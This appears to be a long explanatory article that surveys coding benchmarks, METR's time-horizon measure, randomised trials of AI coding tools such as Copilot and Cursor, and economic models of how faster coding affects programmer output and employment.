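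One task asks for a single function that a program will use to print all of its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but for warnings several lines long it used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. If somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line of these longer warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer had classed this as a flaw that must be fixed before the code could be accepted. No test of the program's present behaviour could have caught it, because the user sees the same text either way.

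In October 2026 Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added larger changes and more criteria for thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a fault in one part of the program when a related part has the same fault, and a careful agent fixes both. Cognition complains that other benchmarks spell out everything, which colleagues rarely do when they request work. It quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that lists which features to leave out and the exact speed to reach.

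When FrontierCode 2.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. The share of the model's changes that cleared every blocker was at least that high and probably higher, because changes that fail a blocker earn nothing and the others can earn less than full marks. If the changes that cleared every blocker earned 80% of the marks on average (an invented figure), the share would be 57%.

Even so, software grades one attempt against criteria that maintainers set in advance, and no maintainer looks at the finished change. Cognition, which itself sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private. This helps keep them out of training data but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

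The size of a lead also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 10 points ahead of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on FrontierCode 1.1 and is 28 points ahead on version 2.0. In other comparisons from late 2026, the leading models were close together. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a 70 and GPT-6 Astra a 67 on its index of coding agents. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, also found Fable ahead on software tests, but found Astra ahead in mathematics.

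Index points can't be converted into hours or money, but at their best these systems can clearly do work that no 2022 system could have started. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models have helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and in 30 hours they put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

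### Measuring ability in hours

METR's best-known measure does come in units of time. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR has people with the relevant skills do a range of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

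*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* the horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. The horizon grew by a factor of about 360 between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-5.

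A system with a three-hour horizon would fail half of three-hour tasks, so people can't hand them over without checking the results. If *b* = 1, a value invented for convenience, the chance of success is 67% on tasks of an hour and a half. It reaches 95% only on tasks 19 times shorter than the horizon, or about nine and a half minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the system works, which may be far less time than the person needed, or more.

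METR's task set has too few long tasks to measure the newest systems precisely. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. Once a system solves nearly every task in the set, the results give only a very rough estimate of the task length at which it would fail half the time. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. It also objected that METR does not test Claude Code or Codex, the products through which programmers use the models, although much of the improvement during 2025 came from such products. If that is right, the published horizons are too short for people who use those products.

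The other doubt is that a horizon based on automatic scoring overstates how much of the work others would accept, as METR's own studies of maintainers suggest.

Some tests are longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, from September 2026, has 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, and gives agents up to 20 hours for each. That limit applies to the agent's time, so it can't be compared with METR's hours of human work. With only 34 tasks, solving one more task in every run raises a model's average score by about three percentage points.

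### Twenty steps in a row

Longer tasks give a system more chances to go wrong, and the arithmetic is unforgiving. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing the job correctly is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

So a system that looks nearly perfect on each step fails almost two jobs in three. To finish 95% of the jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

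The success rate for whole jobs depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. In jobs of 20 steps, an agent that misunderstands 5% of requests, gets every step of those jobs wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes would succeed at 95% of steps and 95% of jobs. An agent that makes exactly one mistake per job, at a random step, would also succeed at 95% of steps but would never finish a job correctly. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with any job success rate from 0% to 95%.

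Real agents probably succeed more than 36% of the time, for two reasons. Mistakes often share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of how the program works, so they pile up in the same jobs. Agents can also run tests and try again. If an agent detects 80% of its mistakes and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 98.8% and its chance of finishing the job to 79%. However, if the 95% was measured on separate, tidy tasks, the rate may be lower at step 15 of a real job, where the agent has to build on its own earlier work.

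### Office and freelance work

Three other benchmarks cover paid work outside programming: GDPval from OpenAI, the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and APEX-Agents from Mercor. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared them for the research group Epoch AI.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Design, video, music and similar projects |
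| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin of the tasks | Professionals devised them | Professionals devised them | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | A language model applies a list of criteria | Experts compare the result with the freelancer's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

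A GDPval task might be to prepare a price quotation for a medical-equipment customer using a spreadsheet of prices. One project in the Remote Labor Index is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. In APEX-Agents, the system has to find what it needs among files on unrelated clients and half-finished projects.

The 74% on GDPval means experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's in 60% of comparisons and called 14% a tie. A customer might care more about how bad the other 26% were. A report that is slightly worse than a professional's is still useful, but a quotation with the wrong price may cost more than several good ones earn. Counting wins doesn't distinguish between the two. Brand and Burnham also pointed out that little is known about whether the experts judged the work as a paying customer would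 or went by appearances.

The 4% score on the Remote Labor Index probably understates the models' ability. The test environment ran on Linux, where Photoshop and other standard design programs do not work, so models had to use weaker substitutes. In the first round they also had only an hour per project. The makers later extended the time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, which suggests that most of the weakness was real at the time. All the scores in the table predate the models that now lead the coding tests.

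Brand and Burnham mainly argue that even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over these occupations. Each task arrives as one complete written request, and the system hands in one result. The request never changes halfway through, and the system doesn't have to ask what the client meant. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply exactly the materials needed. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant material, but like the others it leaves out the company's policies and plans, which an employee has to bear in mind. Brand and Burnham therefore expected AI that scored highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

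This is convincing for an employee whose work consists largely of finding out what needs doing, but weaker for freelancers. Clients bought the projects in the Remote Labor Index as separate packages, for $600 on average, and Brand and Burnham granted that a tidy set of materials is more realistic there. A system that matched freelancers on most of these projects could take a good part of their business without learning how a company works, although somebody would still have to write the brief and handle the revisions.

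### Do economic tests measure something of their own?

If GDPval and similar tests measure an ability that exam questions miss, a firm should look at them separately. Zhu started with 421 model configurations (models at particular effort settings), but the main results are based on the 96 mentioned in the previous section, which had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu found no separate factor for the four economic benchmarks, even after removing the part of each score that release date could predict. A factor is a hidden quantity that explains why certain scores rise and fall together.

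Zhu also hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven, summarized as either one factor or three. Using three factors instead of one lowered the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). This improvement is statistically clear but small, since the scores have a variance of about 1.

So a single number for general ability leaves out information that helps predict economic scores. But the extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so what they add is not specifically economic. The result holds for the linear models, which fitted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. The eleven remaining benchmarks always included the other three economic ones, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone would have been enough.

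None of this tests real economic outcomes, because the data don't include wages, sales or hours of work. An employer can tell from Zhu's results that a model that does well on exams will probably do well on GDPval too, but not whether it will save the firm money.

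## Experiments that gave programmers the tools

The most direct way to find out whether a tool saves programmers time is to give it to some of them and not to others. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool, or for which tasks, so they can attribute any difference in the results that is too large to be luck to the tool. Several groups ran trials like this with Copilot in 2022.

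### Trials of the tools of 2022

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known result, from an experiment that ended on 20 June 2022, the day before Copilot went on general sale. Ninety-five professional programmers, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork, had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read the text of a request and returned the right file or error code. Of the programmers, 45 were randomly given access to Copilot and 50 were not, and both groups could search the web. Participants were timed until their program passed twelve tests, which they could see. Those who finished within half an hour earned $160, and those who took more than two and a half hours earned $20.

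Programmers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average and those without it in 161, which is 55.8% less time (95% interval 21% to 89%). The interval is wide because the averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. This also weakens the comparison a little, because those who finished were not a random subset of each group. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The team did not assess the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests.

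A smaller experiment at about the same time, *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), found no clear time saving from Copilot. Its 24 participants came from two research universities, and all but one were students. Each had 20 minutes to write a short Python program with Copilot and another 20 minutes to write a different one with the editor's ordinary completion feature, which suggests one word at a time. The programs deleted two columns from a spreadsheet file, collected the links on a web page or plotted shampoo sales. Those who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it. Five people failed with Copilot and two without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

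With a sample this small, finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that there was none. An estimate calculated from the p-value of 0.53 puts the plausible true effect anywhere between a saving of about four and a half minutes, or 44%, and a loss of nearly two and a half minutes. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other.

Neither of them observed people doing their jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. The trials took place between September 2022 and December 2023 and covered 4,867 developers. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

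Many developers ignored the offer, which complicated the calculation of this figure. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, and in April the company gave everyone access because the control group was asking for it. Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, and divided the difference in output by the difference in use. If the group with the offer completed 10% more pull requests (an invented figure) and its rate of use was 40 percentage points higher, the effect on users would be 10/0.4, or 25%. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since keen or productive developers may be quicker to sign up. The method used assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool, and dividing by a small difference in use magnifies any noise.

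The data were noisy. Before the trial, the average Microsoft developer completed 0.86 pull requests a week, and in most weeks completed none. The estimated gain at Microsoft was 27%, or roughly one extra pull request a month. The estimates for Accenture (18%) and the manufacturer (54%) were not statistically significant. Because the combined figure weights each trial by its precision, Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of it and the manufacturer, which had the most developers, for about 6%. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial when layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined gain to 21%.

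Evidence on code quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat larger share of code changes after developers adopted Copilot, while at Accenture more attempts to compile the code failed.

### Why tools of the same generation gave different results

Part of the difference arises because one figure measures time saved and the other measures tasks completed. Cutting the time for a task by 55.8% more than doubles output per hour, while completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending about 21% less time on each. Developers at Microsoft also attended meetings, reviewed code and worked out what to build. Suppose 37% of their week resembled the web-server task, a share chosen here to make the figures match. If Copilot cut the time for that part by 55.8% and changed nothing else, they would complete 26% more work.

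The tasks also differed in how much checking they required. The web server task came with an exact description and visible tests, so participants could accept a suggestion and immediately see whether it worked. It was also a standard exercise, probably similar to much of the code Codex was trained on. In the Python study, three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code that the participant spent the remaining time trying to repair. Twelve of the 24 participants found Copilot's code hard to understand and change.

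Experience also seems to affect how much developers gain from AI. At Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on rank and length of service, newer and more junior developers adopted Copilot more often and appeared to gain more from it. Peng and colleagues found the same tendency among freelancers, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company by Paradis, Grey and colleagues, found that developers were about 21% faster with AI on a set task. *How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers’ needs?* (2024), another experiment, found that assistants generally saved time but sometimes slowed experienced participants down. A tool that supplies what newcomers would have to look up is less useful to developers who already know it.

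### METR's trial of early 2025

METR tested this last possibility in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 changes to them. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway.

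Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These tools were well ahead of the Copilot of 2022. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, including any revisions reviewers asked for.

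One objection to counting pull requests is that a developer with an AI tool might split the same work into more of them, which would look like higher output. Cui and colleagues argued that a company's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. METR did not have to rely on that argument, because the developers in its study defined their tasks before anyone knew which ones they could use AI for.

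Some tasks are much longer than others, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to allow for difficulty. They fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *βA* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*,

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The percentage change in time due to AI is then *e*<sup>*β*</sup> − 1. Since the forecast came before the coin flip, the permission to use AI cannot have influenced it.

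The estimated increase was 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks on the AI side were, by chance, slightly longer.

The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for predictions, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

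### Was the slowdown real, and what caused it?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Several involved measurement error, but the evidence did not support most of these. Developers reported their own hours, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the reports. Some developers left tasks unfinished, but those who finished everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI. Developers rarely used AI when it was forbidden, with three cases in 54 recordings.

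A harder objection is that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to how long the task was forecast to take, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, whereas they should have been slowed down more if the extra work explained the slowdown. But their answers were subjective, and METR classed the evidence as unclear.

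Critics can also argue that the developers had not learned to use the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used chatbots. METR found no sign of improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer initially reported as having more than 50 hours of experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer, who had been slower with AI, later told METR that they had misreported their experience and also belonged in that group. Including them brings the estimated speedup for the group to roughly zero, but both estimates are unreliable because they are based on only one or two people.

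The explanations METR found most plausible concern the work itself. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. By the formula from the first section, if 44% of suggestions are usable, AI saves time only when describing the task and reading the result take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. That is hard to achieve for people who write quickly in a program they know by heart. The developers also knew things that nobody had written down. One recalled that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, information the model didn't have.

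The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks developers had done often, while AI could help a lot on unfamiliar ones. A developer who had never used Git hooks (small scripts that run automatically when somebody saves a change) estimated that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. METR warned that the study was too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups.

The developers were free to stop using AI, so the slowdown needs a further explanation. An obvious one is that they mistakenly believed AI was helping. Another is that working with AI took less effort, as some of them reported. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. A developer may reasonably accept slightly slower work if it is easier, although an employer who measures finished work might disagree.

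The trial's main weakness is that it had only sixteen developers. Some came from METR's own contacts, and heavy users of AI may have declined to join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. The lower end of the interval is also close to zero, and a method that allows for the chance selection of developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The trial is good evidence that AI of early 2025 did not save this kind of developer anything like 24% of their time, but weaker evidence that it made them take 19% longer. Becker and colleagues did not extend the finding to most programmers or to new projects.

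### How far people can judge their own speed

Programmers' estimates of their own gains don't err in a consistent direction, so researchers can't simply correct for the error. Peng's freelancers underestimated the benefit. Those who had used Copilot estimated an average gain of 35%, as did those who had only watched a one-minute video about it, which suggests that the estimates depended little on experience of the task. In the Python study, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot even though it had not clearly saved them time.

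The developers in METR's study were better at ranking tasks by how much time AI would save than at estimating the size of the saving. AI did not slow them down on the roughly one third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. A manager could therefore reasonably let such developers choose when to use AI, but should not budget around their estimates of the hours saved.

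### The follow-up and the missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR was more concerned that the estimates were probably biased in a way that more data of the same kind would not fix.

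Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had withheld tasks because they feared being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the researchers will measure a saving of 10%. Randomisation makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it doesn't correct for the tasks left out.

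METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish tasks on which they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, and could not say how long any one task had taken.

METR thought the true saving was probably larger than the estimates and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Both seem likely, given how strongly developers resisted giving up the tools. But this reluctance is poor evidence of how large the saving is, because developers in the first trial were also confident and turned out to be wrong.

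Other designs would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could choose the tasks themselves, so developers couldn't withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. They could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, though people who rely on AI would then be even less likely to join. METR was considering both designs, along with shorter trials at higher pay.

In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the studies. They conjecture that AI speeds up work on new software, but that in long-established projects the benefit shrinks or becomes a loss. This fits the contrast between the freelancers' web server and METR's million-line projects. However, the new recruits in METR's follow-up trial worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, and their estimated saving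 was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals overlap and the missing tasks affect both groups, so this hardly refutes the conjecture. Testing it would take a trial designed for that purpose, and Michels and colleagues found none among the studies they reviewed.

### Faster work, poorer understanding

All these trials ended when the task was done. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) also tested what people knew about their code afterwards. They had 54 computer-science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half the students had a coding agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

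Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements than students with the chatbot. Without looking at their code, all the students then answered twelve questions about it, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored below about four fifths of the chatbot users.

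For the last task, all students had to add features, such as a reset button, to their own code with only the chatbot to help. Those who had first worked with the agent did slightly better, but they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions had been equally good, those who had first worked with the chatbot did better. Unlike the test of understanding, this comparison is not randomised, because a student who got a good result with the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than one who got the same result with the agent.

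Among agent users, those who approved the changes file by file scored higher on the questions than those who let them all through. They had also scored somewhat better on a web programming quiz beforehand, so either their more careful review or their existing skill may explain the difference.

The students worked for about two hours on a small program they would never need again. A professional who expects to maintain the code has more reason to read it, and three quarters of METR's developers said they read every line of AI code. The comparison was also with a restricted chatbot rather than with unaided programming. Still, the result points to a drawback that measuring speed would miss. A programmer who saves time by having an agent write code in January may lose that time in March if a fault appears.

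### 187 measures of productivity

Whether the agent made those students more productive depends on whether productivity includes only the first task or also what they could do with the code afterwards. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. Most papers used only a handful.

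Studies do not even share a common measure of the time it takes to complete a task. Some researchers timed people, some asked them to estimate a percentage, and others had them rate a statement on a scale. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have become slower. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such results can usually show only whether studies agree on the direction of an effect, not on its size.

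Results based on people's perceptions also tend to be more favourable than objective ones. In the papers that explicitly studied productivity, 71% of the 90 perception-based results were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of the 77 objective results. The gap fits METR's finding that people can feel faster than they are, but it does not prove that perceptions are inflated in general, because the two sets of results often come from different people doing different tasks. The tally also counts small and large effects equally.

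Wittig and colleagues also listed the circumstances that researchers had used to explain their results, such as the developer's experience or the task's complexity. They found 44, of which 21 appeared only in METR's first paper. The typical paper discussed one. Most researchers did not record enough about the conditions of their trials to allow comparison, so it is difficult to say why two trials disagree.

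### From assistance to automation

A trial such as METR's compares a person using AI with the same person working alone. Automation depends on what the AI can do without a person, which can differ widely from how much it helps one. METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down in early 2025. That same year, METR's agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without help, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of real tasks from large projects.

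The formula from the first section shows how both can be true. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and describing it to an agent and reviewing the result takes 50 minutes (an invented figure). If the agent succeeds 38% of the time, the programmer loses about four minutes per task on average. At 60%, the programmer saves 22 minutes. Because higher reliability can turn a slowdown into a gain, a slowdown measured with one generation of tools is a poor guide to the next. A gain also doesn't mean that full automation is close, since a tool can halve the time for every task and still need a person for each one.

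Time per task is also a misleading measure when agents work in parallel. A programmer who needs two hours to make a change by hand might instead run four agents and get four finished changes after three hours. A trial that records how long each task was open would show a 50% slowdown, even though output per hour would have risen by a factor of about 2.7.

The tasks covered only part of a programmer's job. METR asked developers to split anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where possible, so a person had already decided what to do and how to divide it. The tasks also did not include reviewing other people's changes or discussing the design. Even if agents could do every task of this kind, researchers could not tell from a trial of two-hour tasks whether agents could also do the rest of the job. To find out, they would have to put agents in charge of a piece of software for months,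 let them decide what to change, and count the hours people spent directing them and fixing what went wrong.

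## What economic theory says about faster tasks

In Peng's 2022 experiment, freelancers using Copilot wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time. The time saved over a whole job depends on how much of the job such a speedup applies to. In a survey reported in Sonar's *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, respondents spent 32% of their working time writing or improving code, and software developers alone spent 39%.

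If coding makes up roughly 30% of a programmer's work and Copilot shortens all of it by 55.8%, the whole job takes 0.30 × 0.558, or about 17%, less time. The programmer can then produce 1/(1 − 0.167) = 1.20 times as much in the same hours. Even if a model wrote all the code instantly, the other 70% of the work would remain a bottleneck, limiting output to 1/0.7 = 1.43 times its original level.

The result depends heavily on the share. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024, who reported spending only about 11% of their week coding, slightly less than they spent on meetings and communication.

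| Share of the job spent coding | Time saved if coding takes 55.8% less time | Rise in output | Largest possible rise, with instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 20% | 43% |
| 39% | 22% | 28% | 64% |

The surveys define coding differently, which probably explains part of the gap between 11% and 39%. Kumar and colleagues listed sixteen activities and counted new features separately from debugging (9%), code review (5%), refactoring and writing tests, while Sonar used six broad categories. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two other surveys in which the share was 16%. Which share to use depends on the tool. The Copilot of 2022 mainly completed code, so a narrow definition suits it. A coding agent also debugs and writes tests, so it affects a larger share of the job and has a higher ceiling.

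These calculations assume that faster coding leaves the rest of the job unchanged. If checking the model's code adds work equal to 5% of the old working week (an invented figure), the time saved falls from 17% to 12% and the rise in output falls from 20% to 13%.

They also assume that every piece of software needs a fixed amount of other work. Sometimes a team can replace some of that work with quickly written code, for example by building two versions of a feature and seeing which one customers prefer instead of debating it in meetings. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one kind of work is a poor replacement for another. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a worked example with a technological and a human component. When the elasticity is 0.5, doubling the efficiency of the technology raises output by only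 a third. With equal weights and an elasticity of 5, the same formula gives a rise of about 48%.

### From output to employment

Suppose programmers do produce 20% more per hour. Whether firms then employ more or fewer of them depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used a simple model of a single industry to analyse this. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage and *L* the number of workers. If competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers, the price is *p* = *w*/*A*. Customers buy a quantity *D*(*p*) at that price, and producing it takes

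*L* = *D*(*w*/*A*) / *A*

workers. The price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *ε* is the same at every price and the wage doesn't change, multiplying output per worker by *A* multiplies employment by

*A*<sup>*ε*−1</sup>.

If each programmer produces 20% more (*A* = 1.2), the price of software falls by a sixth. When the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, is 0.5, customers buy about 10% more software and employment of programmers falls by about 9%. When *ε* = 1, employment stays the same. When *ε* = 2, customers buy 44% more and employment rises by 20%.

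In this model, wages are the only cost. Suppose instead that programmers' wages make up half the cost of supplying software and the other half, for servers, sales and support, stays the same. The price then falls by only 8%. At *ε* = 2, sales rise by 19%, and since each programmer produces 20% more, employment falls by about 1% instead of rising by 20%. An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to protect jobs if programmers' wages are a small part of the cost.

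Bessen's main evidence is historical. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. Employment later collapsed, from over 300,000 production workers in broadwoven textiles in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of this loss. Bessen noted in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* that productivity had grown at similar rates in both periods, so the speed of technical progress can't explain why employment first rose and then fell.

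Bessen's explanation is that *ε* fell. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the most important uses, such as a first set of clothes, and each fall in price made many more uses affordable. Once people had enough clothes and curtains, further price cuts raised sales only a little. Steel and cars went through a similar cycle.

Software may still be early in that cycle. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that lower costs will make it worthwhile to build many applications that nobody would have built before, but it leaves open whether total demand will grow more than proportionally.

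Bessen's model also assumes that more software requires more people, because technology makes workers more productive but does not replace them entirely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops this assumption in a simulation where firms can fill positions with AI workers. At an elasticity of 1.5, Bessen's formula would predict more jobs, but unemployment in the simulation rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew and could put AI workers into new positions. Firms still dismissed 14 and 9 people per run, compared with 22 at an elasticity of 1.5. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in all three cases. The simulated economy is made up, but the results suggest that *ε* has to be well above 1 to protect jobs if AI can do a whole job.

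The relevant elasticity also differs between a firm and its industry. A firm that cuts its prices can take customers from competitors, so it may hire even when the industry needs fewer people overall. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, estimated that adopting Copilot cut large firms' technical hiring by 29% with no change in their total technical headcount, and they warned that the effect on the whole market could be weaker or stronger. They also pointed out that firms can move tasks between roles, which Bessen's formula leaves out. Demand for junior programmers may therefore fall while demand for experienced ones does not.

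### From coding to the whole economy

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that the United States spends $400 billion to $600 billion a year in wages on coding tasks. They found that programmers who used AI at the average rate for Americans on GitHub at the end of 2024 made 2.4% more code contributions, a gain they valued at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. That is at most 0.05% of US national income, which was roughly $29 trillion. Using the larger savings found in randomised trials, they estimated a gain of $64 billion to $96 billion, or 0.2% to 0.3% of national income.

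Even if AI cut the time for every coding task in the country by 55.8%, it would save only $220 billion to $330 billion, around 1% of national income. Daniotti and colleagues also valued the extra code at current wages, although code may become less valuable as it becomes more plentiful. But the calculation leaves out whatever people do with software they could not have afforded before. Still, cheaper coding alone cannot transform the economy. Anyone who estimates a much larger gain has to assume that language models will speed up other kinds of work or produce things that don't exist yet.

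### Exposure ratings

In March 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI studied other kinds of work in *GPTs are GPTs*, using a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They rated a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about.

The researchers distinguished tasks for which a chatbot would be enough from tasks that would also require other software. For example, GPT-4 alone may get the details of a legal case wrong, but the company Casetext combined language models with legal search to give lawyers more accurate results. The ratings came from the researchers, contractors with experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.

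Most of the exposure in the study depended on products that did not yet exist. The human raters and GPT-4 both judged about 15% of tasks to be exposed to a chatbot alone. When they included software that could be built on the model, the human figure rose to 47% and GPT-4's to 56%. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% had half or more exposed with the additional software included.

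The human raters and GPT-4 agreed only weakly about which tasks a chatbot could already speed up. Their labels matched for 80.8% of tasks, but two raters who each picked about 15% of tasks at random would match on about 75%, because both would leave most tasks unmarked. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when the additional software counted, so they agreed more about what might become possible than about what a chatbot could do at the time.

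Eloundou and colleagues did not predict whether or when anyone would use the technology for these tasks. A hospital might never buy the software, or a regulation might require a person to do the work anyway. Most of the raters lacked experience in the occupations they judged, and a list of tasks may omit unwritten knowledge that a worker needs. The exposure measure also does not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them.

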